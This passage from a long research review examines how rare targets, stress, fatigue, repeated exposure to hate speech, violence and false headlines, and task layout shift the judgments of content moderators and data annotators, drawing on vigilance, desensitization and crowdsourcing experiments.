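The samples that Meta uses to estimate prevalence resemble a baggage search in that targets are rare. Nudity makes up only about 0.1% of what people view on Instagram, so if the samples are random, a reviewer may look at a thousand items to find one violation. Reviewers who know this have good reason to expect no violations, and people who know that targets are rare tend to miss them even without feedback. These misses would make Meta's prevalence estimates too low.

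Rating the replies of a chatbot that gets safer with each round of training is more like the ethics board task. The raters may see fewer dangerous replies each month, and often nobody tells them whether a rating was right. They might start to mark mildly rude or medically vague replies as unsafe. The share of replies marked unsafe would then stay flat, and developers would conclude that the training had stopped working.

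A sudden rise in violations could have the reverse effect. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. After a coup, a queue may fill with footage as graphic as the Sudanese video, and labelers without feedback might begin to label milder injuries as acceptable.

Platforms could try to correct for rarity by adding gold items with feedback, but the results so far are mixed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for rare letters, and scattering known targets with feedback among the ordinary trials reduced misses. The benefit depended on how often the known targets matched the letter people were looking for. Gold items that are mostly nudity might therefore do little to help a labeler catch threats. Bursts of common targets with feedback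 also reduce misses, but they increase false alarms (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*).

These shifts can happen without anyone being tired or upset, which complicates research on strain. If violations are more common in the morning than in the afternoon, labels may drift for that reason alone. Boredom might still play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. That would fit the lapses found in vigilance experiments.

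### Short bouts of stress

Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas pooled experiments on brief stress in 2016. According to Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, they found that stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or tasks. People under stress were also worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at holding back a habitual response. Dang argued that the researchers had misclassified many of the tasks used to measure these last two abilities. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the classification followed earlier research. The dispute did not concern the findings on memory and flexibility.

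The memory result fits the earlier prediction about complicated policies, and the loss of flexibility should matter most where a queue switches between hate speech and graphic violence. Better control of habits could even help someone who has just removed twenty items in a row and then meets an acceptable one. These effects may not be large. In the shock experiment described earlier, fear increased d′ rather than reducing it, and only by about 0.1.

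The exceptions make it hard to predict who would be affected. In *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, stress briefly improved task-switching, which the pooled results suggest it should impair. In *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only*, stress reduced cognitive flexibility only in men, and in *Acute stress impacts reaction times in older but not in young adults*, the effect on reaction times depended on age.

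*Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a second meta-analysis, in which stress significantly affected decisions under uncertainty only when seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. Crowd work paid by the item may be such a situation, since each quick answer earns money and few are audited. A stressed worker might rush more than a calm one, but nobody in these experiments was labeling for pay.

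### The dispute over ego depletion

For years, many psychologists would have explained a tired labeler's mistakes by ego depletion, a term Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. According to this theory, all acts of self-control draw on one limited supply, so effort on one task leaves less for the next, even an unrelated one. An early meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations. Hagger and Chatzisarantis, who worked on that meta-analysis, acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016) that another team got a figure close to zero after correcting for bias toward small positive studies.

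Hagger and colleagues then organized a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. Participants did an easy or a difficult version of a task that involved the letter "e", then took a test that required them to respond correctly despite conflicting information. Drummond and Philipp (2017) report in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that the difference between the groups was trivial and not statistically significant. With that many people, an effect near 0.62 would have been hard to miss.

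Defenders of the theory blamed the replication's first task. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to resist the habit under new rules. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the replication skipped the step that builds this habit, so it may not have tired anyone's self-control. That objection is reasonable, but it applies to only one experiment. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016), in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, also found no depletion effect using a different and very popular task, in which people watch a video while controlling their attention. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, which used data from another large replication project, found no effect either.

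Vohs and colleagues published another multi-site test in 2021 and again found no clear effect. Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the test did not settle whether ego depletion exists. Even so, the theory predicts a medium-sized effect, so it should not need this much defense.

The replications make it unlikely that a few minutes of hard self-control noticeably worsen performance on a different task immediately afterwards. A moderator who has just kept their temper with a manager will probably label the next post as well as usual. But the replications provide almost no evidence about five hours of the same work. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that resource theories of vigilance concern specific mental resources that the task uses up, not a general store of willpower. The vigilance decrement appears within a single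 task, and it would remain even if ego depletion did not exist.

### How far the results transfer

A moderator's work differs from Mackworth's clock test in pace and complexity. Moderators take 10 to 30 seconds per decision, which is much slower than the tasks Parasuraman counted as fast, where something new appeared at least every 2.5 seconds. On his account, moderators' criteria should rise without any loss of sensitivity. But See and colleagues found an average drop in sensitivity of 0.78 in slow tasks with symbolic material and a remembered standard, which arguably describes the work of a labeler who applies a policy from memory. That figure rests on only three conditions, and the symbolic material in these experiments could be a blurry digit. Deciding whether a joke praises a massacre is a different kind of problem, and a more interesting one, so it may hold attention for longer.

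Training does not seem to offer much protection. The radar operators were trained, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how rarity affected their criterion. The volunteers who learned to perform automatically had practiced one simple task, whereas moderators judge new material all day under changing rules. The gap between laboratory and job is smaller for crowd workers. Lyu and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers also buy labels, so some of them may well have been labelers.

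The main difficulty in applying these experiments to labeling work is that they were short. Mackworth's longest sessions lasted two hours, and the novices in the blood-cell experiment finished in about one. Some effects outlast the conditions that produced them. In the study of skin lesions, people who had just done a block with rare targets and feedback stayed stricter in the next block. But Albrecht and Spektor consider it unclear whether widened categories are a lasting change or a passing reaction to recent items. The answer would affect how to look for drift. If a labeler's standard resets overnight, the same drift will recur every day, and comparing labels from early and late in the day will reveal it. If it doesn't reset, morning and afternoon labels may look alike while both move a little further from the policy each month.

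## Experiments on repeated exposure to violence, hate and false claims

Repeated exposure could change a labeler's standards over weeks, not just within a shift. Psychologists have repeatedly shown people hate speech, violent games or false headlines and then measured what they felt, what they believed or how severe the material seemed. People's feelings usually weaken a little and the material seems a little less severe, while their belief in repeated claims grows. None of these experiments tested whether people applied a written content policy correctly, so they are only indirect evidence about labeling errors. The most relevant experiment tested professional moderators, but it measured their beliefs.

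### Hate speech that comes to seem milder

Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, ran two surveys and an experiment in Poland. In one survey, 1,007 adults said how often they came across hate speech against Muslims or gay people, then rated six abusive statements for offensiveness on a seven-point scale. Those who came across hate speech more often found the statements less offensive and were less willing to have members of these groups as colleagues, neighbors or relatives. A survey of 682 teenagers found a similar pattern for refugees. But we can't tell from the surveys whether exposure caused the difference, because prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common and may never have found it offensive.

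Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* describes an experiment in which university students thought they were judging the design and readability of five pages from discussion forums. Half of them saw one hateful comment among the five on each page. All the students then rated 15 statements that disparaged various groups. Those who had read the hateful comments found the statements less offensive and expressed more prejudice.

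Only 76 students took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Five hateful comments are also far fewer than a moderator would see in a week. It is unclear whether the students had become numb, because an insult may look mild to someone who has just read a worse one. The rise in prejudice may matter more for labeling, because Sap and colleagues found that crowd workers with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist.

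Soral and colleagues measured perceived severity and attitudes. In *Hate Speech Epidemic* (2020), two of them, Bilewicz and Soral, went further and proposed that desensitization makes people less able to recognize offensive language. Lower ratings don't establish this, because someone who takes one point off every rating still puts the statements in the same order and can tell offensive from harmless ones as well as before. In signal detection terms, their criterion may have risen, but their sensitivity (d′) has not changed.

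### Milder ratings without fewer removals

In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 2,622 Germans and Americans to act as moderators. Each person saw eight invented posts, rated how offensive and hateful they were, and chose what should happen to the post and its sender. People rated the second to eighth posts as less offensive and hateful than the first, which is consistent with desensitization, but they were more willing to delete the later posts.

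The first post may have been a special case, since people had nothing to compare it with and may have needed time to get used to deleting posts. Still, someone who saw only the severity ratings would have predicted fewer deletions. The extra deletions cannot be counted as errors or improvements, because participants were giving personal preferences, which have no correct answers.

In the same study, people wanted harsher sanctions for posts they found more hateful, but they differed in how much hate they would tolerate. About 60% found a post saying that women should be punched in the face very or extremely hateful, and no more than 52% wanted it deleted. Perceived severity can also change without much effect on decisions. Participants who first read about planned government regulation or a free speech campaign rated the posts two or three points less hateful on a 100-point scale than those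 who read a neutral introduction, but mostly wanted the same action taken. The exception was that Americans who read about free speech were more likely to want no action.

Exposure might even make people stricter. After judging the eight posts, participants were less likely to agree that people should be able to express opinions that others find deeply offensive. *Hate Speech versus Free Speech*, an experiment with 1,045 Germans, found no significant change in views on regulation after people viewed and rated hate speech. Neither result suggests that rating hate speech for a few minutes makes people want less of it removed.

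It is also uncertain what people become used to. In *When Hatred Becomes Mundane*, a University of Oslo thesis, Langenkamp had American crowd workers read half of a set of offensive statements and then rate the whole set. They rated the familiar statements as no less offensive than the new ones, but their ratings fell as the task went on. Such a drift would matter more to a platform than labelers getting used to one slur, because it would also affect posts they have never seen. The workers may have become less sensitive, or they may have learned how bad the statements could get and saved the highest ratings for the worst.

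Repeating the same description has clearer effects when people judge misdeeds. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, Effron found that people judged misdeeds as less unethical and less deserving of punishment when they had seen the descriptions before. This suggests that milder feelings about a misdeed can affect what people want done about it.

In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) showed participants that each repeated misdeed had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings but no longer made their moral judgments more lenient. The researchers think that signs of public outrage made the misdeeds seem worse and offset the weaker emotion.

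### Violent games, films and other people's pain

Much of the experimental research on desensitization concerns entertainment. Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman (2007), in *The effect of video game violence on psychological desensitization to real life*, had students (257, according to GameSpot's *Study*) play a violent or nonviolent video game for 20 minutes. The students then watched ten minutes of real violence, including shootings and prison fights, while the researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a common sign of emotional arousal. CBS News reported that the two groups had similar readings just before the film, but the students who had played violent games reacted less to it.

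These readings measure emotion, or at least its physical signs. They do not show whether the students thought the violence was less severe, and nobody asked the students to apply a rule to it. A student whose pulse stayed steady during a stabbing would presumably still have identified it correctly.

In *Comfortably Numb* (Bushman and Anderson, 2009), students played a game and then, while filling in a long questionnaire, heard a loud fight outside the laboratory in which someone was hurt. The study had 320 students, according to the University Record's *Violent media numb viewers to pain of others*. Those who had played a violent game took an average of 73 seconds to help, compared with 16 seconds for the others, according to the university release quoted by Piippo (2009) in *violent video games movies numb people*. They were also less likely to notice and report the fight, and those who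 did report it judged it less serious.

Labelers who behaved the same way might flag less violence because it seemed milder, or overlook some of it. However, deciding whether to leave a room and help a stranger involves courage, politeness and doubt about what is going on, and little of this applies to a labeler at a screen.

Callous people may choose violent entertainment, which is one objection to research on its effects. The two experiments with games address this by assigning participants at random. Bushman and Anderson also staged a scene outside a cinema in which a young woman with an injured ankle struggled to pick up her crutches. People who had just watched a violent film were slower to help. The researchers staged the same scene before some showings to check whether the audience for violent films was less helpful to begin with.

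Short exposure is a more serious limitation. National Geographic's *Violent films and games delay people from helping others* notes that the results come from brief, specific experiences, and that commercial interests and political values influence the wider debate. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* (Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues, 2023) cites a longitudinal study in which the drop in empathy after playing video games did not last. If moderators recover as quickly, numbness could affect how they label the next few items but would not build up over a career.

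Pillai and colleagues, however, cite studies in which desensitization to unpleasant material lasted for days or longer. In their own experiment, they texted headlines about corporate misdeeds to 607 people over 15 days and asked for ratings on the sixteenth. Repetition slightly softened people's judgments of the misdeeds, with an effect about half as large as in laboratory experiments. They also mention that people may regain their sensitivity over time, especially in a different setting. Moderators usually return to the same desk and the same kind of material, so a night at home may help them less than it would help a student who has left the laboratory.

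Pluta and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 young Polish adults to look for signs of numbness as they read online comments and short stories. Half the participants read hateful comments about Arab and Muslim migrants, while the rest read comments on social issues that could also be rude but did not attack a minority. Between blocks of comments, everyone read short stories about Polish and Arab men, some of whom were in physical pain. The researchers focused partly on the right temporoparietal junction, a region that is active when people think about what others believe or feel.

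In the group that had read hateful comments, this region was less active during painful stories than during painless ones. The other group showed no significant difference. The pattern was the same for Polish and Arab men, which suggests that hate speech about one group might dull responses to people in general. This effect would matter for moderators who move from a hate speech queue to one about self-harm.

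But the participants' own ratings of their empathy for the men in pain did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the groups. On a four-point scale, those who had read hateful comments averaged 3.23 and the others 3.55. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on ratings. It measured a neural response and self-reported empathy, neither of which shows whether a person would recognize a threat or a slur.

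### Professional moderators and repeated headlines

Repeated exposure could desensitize moderators to harmful material, and it could also lead them to believe it. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a claim more believable after seeing it before, and former moderators have told reporters that they came to believe conspiracy theories they had reviewed. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested moderators at TaskUs, a contractor that reviews content for large technology companies. Most were in India or the Philippines, and all had been with the company for at least three months.

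In the first experiment, 199 moderators took part during their shifts. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. After completing some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of the original 16 headlines and 32 new ones, also half true and half false, on a six-point scale.

The moderators rated familiar headlines as more accurate than new ones, by 0.10 points on average (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). They rated 48.5% of the familiar headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, or the 7.1% relative increase given in the paper's abstract.

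Repetition raised belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts. If the 3.2-point difference applied equally to both kinds, a moderator who removed every headline they thought was false would leave up about 32 more of every 1,000 false headlines when the headlines were familiar, and would wrongly remove about 32 fewer of every 1,000 true ones. This would be close to a pure shift in criterion, because the moderators distinguished true from false headlines about as well when the headlines were familiar as when they were new.

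Lin and colleagues tested a remedy with 997 members of the public in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. They asked some participants to rate each headline's accuracy, instead of how interesting it was, when it first appeared. In both countries, repetition made false headlines more believable to people who had rated interest, but not to those who had rated accuracy.

A second experiment with 239 other moderators gave a similar result. Among the 134 who rated interest, false headlines gained 0.09 points from repetition (0.01 to 0.18). Among the 105 who rated accuracy, the effect of repetition was 0.15 points lower (0.02 to 0.28), enough to cancel the gain. Both intervals come close to zero, so the benefit for moderators could be very small. Another 50 moderators dropped out, and the researchers don't know which version of the task they had. The much larger experiments with the public make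 it more likely that the remedy works.

The participants in these two experiments were professional moderators, but the study measured their belief in headlines rather than their moderation decisions. Their answers were judged by whether the claims were true, whereas moderation depends on a platform's rules, which may allow many false claims and prohibit a true statement that reveals someone's address. Belief matters little when moderators review gore or slurs. The results are most relevant to misinformation policies, where a moderator who relies on a feeling of familiarity could let a false claim through.

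The experiments could understate the problem in such queues, because moderators may see a popular falsehood dozens of times, whereas the participants saw each headline only once before the test. In Pillai and colleagues' study, belief continued to rise with further exposures, but each one added less. The experiments could also overstate the problem, because a moderator who checks a claim against a policy on false information is already thinking about accuracy, as the remedy requires. Rating headlines for interest may resemble ordinary scrolling more than it resembles moderation.

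Lin and colleagues suggest that companies occasionally ask moderators to judge whether a post is accurate, even when their main task is something else. This would be easy to try. A general warning might not be enough, since *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no significant difference in the effect between studies that warned people some statements might be false and studies that didn't. Cues about whether a particular statement was true did make a difference.

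Accuracy prompts may also stop repetition from making false claims more believable without stopping it from making their publication seem less unethical. In experiments by Effron and Raj, summarized by Bownds (2020) in *repeated fake headlines feel more moral*, people thought it less unethical to publish a fake headline if they had seen it before, even when it was labeled false and they disbelieved it. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, replicated the finding with a larger set of false headlines. A moderator could therefore know that a rumor is false and still feel that it does little harm.

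### From a weaker feeling to a wrong label

Numbness will change a label only if the labeler's decision depends on the feeling and the item is close to the threshold for removal. Suppose a labeler removes any post they rate above 4 on a seven-point severity scale, and months of exposure lower every rating by half a point. The labeler still removes a beheading video whose rating falls from 7 to 6.5, but now leaves up a cruel joke whose rating falls from 4.3 to 3.8. If one post in twenty was originally rated between 4 and 4.5, about 5% of the labels will change. Some of those changes may be improvements, because the policy may allow the joke.

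The share of labels that change also depends on the policy, since numbness should cause few errors when the policy relies on visible facts. Estimating an error rate from a fall in emotional response therefore requires knowing the policy and how many items are borderline.

Platforms that rotate staff could test whether repeated exposure numbs moderators and changes their labels, without exposing anyone to extra harm. They could randomly assign moderators who are due to change queues to a month of either graphic violence or counterfeit goods. Both queues should contain the same share of violations, since a change in that share can shift labels even if no one has become numb. Before and after that month, both groups would label new gold items, including war footage, cruelty to animals and hate speech, with plenty of borderline cases. For some of these items, the researchers would also measure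 skin conductance or ask how upsetting the material was. They should not ask this just before a labeling decision, because the question might prompt moderators to base the label on their feelings.

If numbness causes errors, moderators from the violence queue should react less to war footage and miss more violations than the other group, mainly in borderline cases. Their labels for unfamiliar material should change less, unless the numbing is as general as Pluta and colleagues suspect. The researchers could also give half of each group a rule based on visible facts and the other half a rule about intent to shock. A larger rise in misses under the rule about shock would be good evidence that moderators had partly relied on the lost feeling to spot violations. If emotional responses weakened but sensitivity and criterion stayed the same under both rules, the numbness might still be a reason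 to worry about the moderators, but it would not explain errors in their labels.

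## Annotation experiments on order, session length and breaks

Crowd workers who label tweets as hateful do much of what a moderator does, so experiments on them apply more directly to moderation than experiments on clock watching or violent games. Researchers have rearranged the questions, followed workers for months and given them breaks. These studies measure how labels or accuracy change during annotation work, although several used harmless material. Their evidence about strain is weaker because the researchers usually had to guess who was tired.

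### Five layouts for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 American crowd workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Each worker labeled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned layouts. All workers read the same definitions, and every tweet received three sets of labels in each layout.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
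|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers who went through the whole batch looking only for hate speech found a quarter more of it than workers who answered both questions on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. The experiment doesn't show whether workers using the single screen ticked one box and moved on, or whether seeing the two categories side by side made them stricter about the difference.

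The last two rows are relevant to fatigue because these workers finished their batch and then saw the same tweets again with the other question. Offensive labels were 4.6 percentage points less common when that question came second, and hate speech labels were 1.7 points less common. When the questions alternated tweet by tweet, order made almost no difference to offensive labels, but hate speech labels were 1.4 points less common when that question came second.

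These changes are small, and the evidence for the smallest is weak. Kern and colleagues report a t value of 5.93 for the 1.4-point gap, but a simple test that treats all the labels as independent gives only about 2. Accounting for the dozens of labels each worker gave would normally lower it further, though matching the labels tweet by tweet could raise it. But Kern and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues that found a much larger gap, with workers labeling 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

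Suppose that 60% of the tweets are offensive and that workers distinguish them from the others as well as the fresh labeler in the earlier example (a d′ of 2). A rise in the criterion from 0 to 0.2 would then produce roughly the 4.6-point drop, and misses would grow from 16% to 21% of the offensive tweets. This is only an illustration, because the study had no trusted answers, and Kern and colleagues deliberately did not treat the tweets' original labels as correct. The drop could just as well consist of false alarms that workers stopped making.

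Kern and colleagues then used the labels from each layout to train copies of BERT, an early language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive labels and its accuracy on negative labels. The models scored from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech when tested against labels pooled from all five layouts. The model trained on single-screen labels scored lowest for offensive language.

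For hate speech, the models' predictions agreed more across layouts than the workers' majority labels did (0.75 to 0.84, compared with 0.48 to 0.60), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Training seems to have reduced the effect of many differences in the labels for individual tweets. It would help less against a shift that affected most workers in the same direction.

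Kern and colleagues suspected fatigue because models for offensive language scored worse when tested on labels from the second half of the work than on labels from the first half. Less careful labeling by tired workers would produce such a drop. The hate speech models showed no such difference, although they needed more training data to reach acceptable performance with labels from the second half. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested for fatigue.

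### Why later labels might be milder

Suppose a group of labelers marks 30% of posts as hateful in the first hour and 25% in the second, although the posts are equally bad on average. Fatigue is an obvious explanation, particularly if the labelers have started answering "not hateful" out of habit. Beck, whose dissertation applies survey research to annotation, points out that surveys and annotation both give people something to judge and a fixed set of answers. Kern and colleagues cite research that found errors to be more common in later survey questions. This supports the fatigue explanation, but the evidence comes from questionnaires rather than annotation.

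Labelers might also be answering "no" to avoid follow-up questions, even when they aren't tired. Lewitzka and colleagues' moderation exercise and the hate speech scheme in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) both asked follow-up questions only after a "yes". Some survey respondents give false answers to shorten the questionnaire, and labelers could do the same.

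This explanation cannot account for the layout experiment's results. Workers with separate screens saw the same number of screens whatever they answered, so a "yes" created no extra work for them. A platform could guard against the problem in a similar way by collecting all the yes-or-no decisions first and asking the follow-up questions later, preferably of someone else.

The drop in offensive labels in the batch layout probably had to do with the time between the two questions or with seeing all the tweets again, rather than with the wording of the definitions. The instructions defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements of hate speech, but then gave an example of a tweet that was both. A worker who had already called a tweet hate speech might have hesitated to call it offensive as well. But the same hesitation should have lowered the rate of offensive labels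 when one question came straight after the other, and the rate did not fall there.

Several explanations remain. The workers may have been tired or bored. They may have become desensitized to abuse in general, or these tweets may have seemed milder the second time, as repeated misdeeds did in Effron's experiments. The workers may also have compared each tweet with the worst in the batch, since by then they had seen the whole batch. Kern and colleagues' design cannot separate these explanations, because everyone who reached the second half had done more work, read more abuse and seen the same tweets before.

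Learning could also lower the flagging rate, which would be an improvement. A new labeler who flags every slur will flag fewer posts after understanding that the policy allows people to quote a slur to condemn it. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) has a suitable design for studying this. Annotators labeled the same texts for social influence techniques before and after the main annotation work, and the researchers compared the two sets of labels and the time spent on each text. Hate speech researchers could use the same procedure with their own material.

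To distinguish between learning, fatigue, desensitization and comparison effects, an experimenter would need to give different workers the same posts in different random orders, with trusted answers for many of the borderline ones. If workers are learning, false alarms should fall without a rise in misses, and the improvement should last until the next morning. If they are tired, they should recover after a rest, even if the material stays the same. If they are desensitized, they should flag more again after switching to an unfamiliar kind of abuse. If they are judging posts by comparison with earlier ones, those who start with the mildest posts should be stricter about an ambiguous joke than those who start with calls for murder.

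These predictions overlap. For instance, a labeler who recovers after switching from racist to sexist abuse may have been bored rather than desensitized, since a change of topic can relieve boredom. Adding a group that switches to counterfeit goods and then returns to racist abuse would help separate the two, because the switch would relieve boredom but might be too short to restore a dulled reaction.

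### Workers who kept going for months

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) examined about nine million annotations of ordinary photographs by crowd workers who did the same task for months, and found almost no decline in quality. If fatigue built up over weeks of repetitive work, it should be visible in such records. Some workers described parts of a picture, some wrote questions and answers about it, and others checked those questions and answers.

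Long service alone doesn't greatly reduce accuracy in simple annotation work. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. Checkers agreed with the majority slightly more at the end (89.0%) than at the start (88.1%), and by the end they were also about a quarter faster. The median worker in the description task spent roughly 23 hours on it, and the busiest 1% averaged the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

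Hata and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, which was reasonable for photographs. The researchers' own judgments matched the majority in 98.2% of a sample of 1,000. When new workers judged 15,000 items again six months later, the majority reached the same verdict 99.3% of the time. Agreement this high seems unlikely for hate speech. If most workers' judgments of more disputed material drifted in the same direction, the majority vote would drift with them, and comparing workers against it would not reveal the change.

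The study is evidence against a slow decline in accuracy over a worker's whole time on a task, but it is hardly any evidence against a decline within a session. Hata and colleagues plotted each worker's accuracy from the first task to the last, which for many people covered weeks of intermittent work. Someone who got worse every afternoon and recovered every morning would look steady on that chart.

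Workers could also stop whenever they liked, which could hide a decline in accuracy. If 100 people start at 95% accuracy and 30 of them slip to 85% and quit, the remaining 70 still average 95%, but the average would have dropped to 92% if everyone had stayed. Hata and colleagues compared each worker's own early and late tasks, so a long slump before quitting would have shown up. But they excluded workers who quit before 100 tasks, which left only 657 of the 2,674 workers who described pictures and 177 of the 3,913 checkers.

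In their follow-up experiment, some workers left. They randomly assigned a strict or a lenient standard to 1,134 workers who were checking picture descriptions, and told some of them how they were doing. Each task had 58 questions, three of which were gold items. A worker's rating, calculated from the last 30 gold items, had to stay at or above 96% under the strict standard and 70% under the lenient one.

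Workers under the lenient standard kept their accuracy up even though they didn't have to. Average ratings were between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and neither the standard nor the feedback made a statistically significant difference. But of the 267 workers who faced the strict standard and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once it fell below 96%. Under the lenient standard, almost everyone kept working even after their rating dropped below 70%, and many recovered.

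These gold items were intentionally easy. One paired the words "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Such items can detect inattention, but they would not show that a labeler had grown more tolerant of borderline insults. Hata and colleagues found that a worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy near the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average, and they suggest using fewer gold items on people who start well. This would be risky for harmful content, because it would remove the items most likely to show that a good labeler had changed.

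Accuracy can also hold steady while people put in less effort. About 7% of the workers describing pictures and 2% of those writing questions ended up submitting near-identical sentences that were technically correct because they were true of almost any picture. When a moderator chooses between "remove" and "keep", the answers don't show low effort unless the posts are hard enough for a careless answer to be wrong.

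Employees have fewer ways to avoid a task than crowd workers do. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes an annotator at a data firm who could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game. She was advised to skip the item, because low accuracy and low hourly counts would look bad in her performance evaluation. The firm's accuracy figures would stay high, but it would collect fewer labels for ambiguous cases. If tired moderators do the same, a safety classifier will get too few examples of the content that is hardest to judge, even if every recorded label is correct.

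### Giving people a break

A break is a more direct test of fatigue, because rest should help someone who is tired but do little for someone who has learned to apply the policy more narrowly. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) tested very short breaks in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*. Crowd workers had at least an hour of tasks available, with breaks for a comic, breaks for a small gambling game, or no breaks. Some rated Wikipedia articles, some decided whether two database entries described the same thing, and others identified the subject of an image. Each combination of task and break condition had 30 workers, for a total of 270 submissions.

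The breaks mainly affected how long people stayed. According to the reported regression, workers rating Wikipedia articles completed about three times as many tasks with the game as without a break, and more than four times as many with the comic. In the database task, workers completed more with the comic, and the game had no clear effect. In the image task, workers given the game quit sooner, completing less than half as many tasks as those without a break. Rzeszotarski and colleagues think a game takes too much effort to be restful when the task consists of quick, simple judgments.

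They also placed gold items among the tasks and found slight improvements in accuracy that were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that short breaks don't help. The groups were small, and if tired people who would otherwise have left stayed because of a comic, their mistakes would lower the measured accuracy of the group that had breaks. For a fair comparison, everyone would do the same number of items, or each person's accuracy would be compared just before and just after a break.

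Two years later, the same team returned to the idea in *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015), calling the interruptions "micro-diversions". For a moderation company, the effect on retention has a drawback. Crowd workers who stay longer reduce the recruiting a researcher has to do, but a moderator who stays longer in a queue of violent videos also sees more violence. That moderator may need a break from the content itself, and a comic between two videos of beatings could feel grotesque.

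### Forgetting a rare category

Labelers may also make errors late in a batch because they haven't needed a rule for a while. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, distinguish mistakes, which people make because they never understood a category, from slips, which they make despite understanding it. A moderator who knows the rule on self-harm might slip after two hours of only hate speech, because self-harm no longer comes to mind.

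One experiment on order used tweets about hurricanes. Crowd workers sorted a sequence of about 20 tweets into categories such as damage to buildings and offers of help. The experiment focused on the rarest category, tweets about the people affected. Two of these appeared near the start and a third at the end, after a long run of other kinds. Among 44 workers, 32% mislabeled the first, 18% the second and 48% the third. The error rate for the third was significantly higher than for the other two (p = 0.03).

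Fatigue is an unlikely explanation after so few tweets, so this is some evidence that errors can rise late in a batch for other reasons. It is not strong evidence of forgetting. A second group of 38 workers saw the first tweet of the rare category after eight others, and only 13% of them got it wrong. If forgetting alone caused the errors, this group should have made more of them than the first group, which saw only three tweets beforehand. The wording of individual tweets shouldn't matter much, since the researchers rotated them among the positions, but with so few workers the percentages could easily have come out differently.

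Pandey and colleagues also simulated how forgetting would affect a classifier that learns from a stream of human labels. The probability that the simulated labeler makes an error rises with t, the number of steps since the category last appeared:

error probability = γ / (1 + e^(−αt + λ))

The other letters set how fast and how far the labeler forgets. With the values the researchers estimated from their crowd experiment (α = 0.0434, λ = 0.9025 and γ = 0.75), the labeler is wrong about 22% of the time immediately after seeing the category, 37% after 20 steps and 59% after 50. The researchers also tried a schedule that held back tweets from the category likely to cause the most errors, either by appearing too often or by confusing the classifier. Classifiers trained this way did better than those trained on the usual selection of uncertain tweets. When the simulated labeler never forgot, the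 schedules performed about equally well.

The simulation estimates the effects of forgetting but can't test whether people forget in this way, because it assumes they do. Its error rates also seem very high for professional moderators, who use the same categories every day and can look up the policy. Still, showing labelers occasional examples of each rare category would be an easy precaution, and it might also reduce the number of violations they miss because they expect violations to be rare. Pandey and colleagues left workload and stress out of their experiments, so it remains unknown whether tired or distressed labelers forget sooner.

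### The same person and the same item, two weeks later

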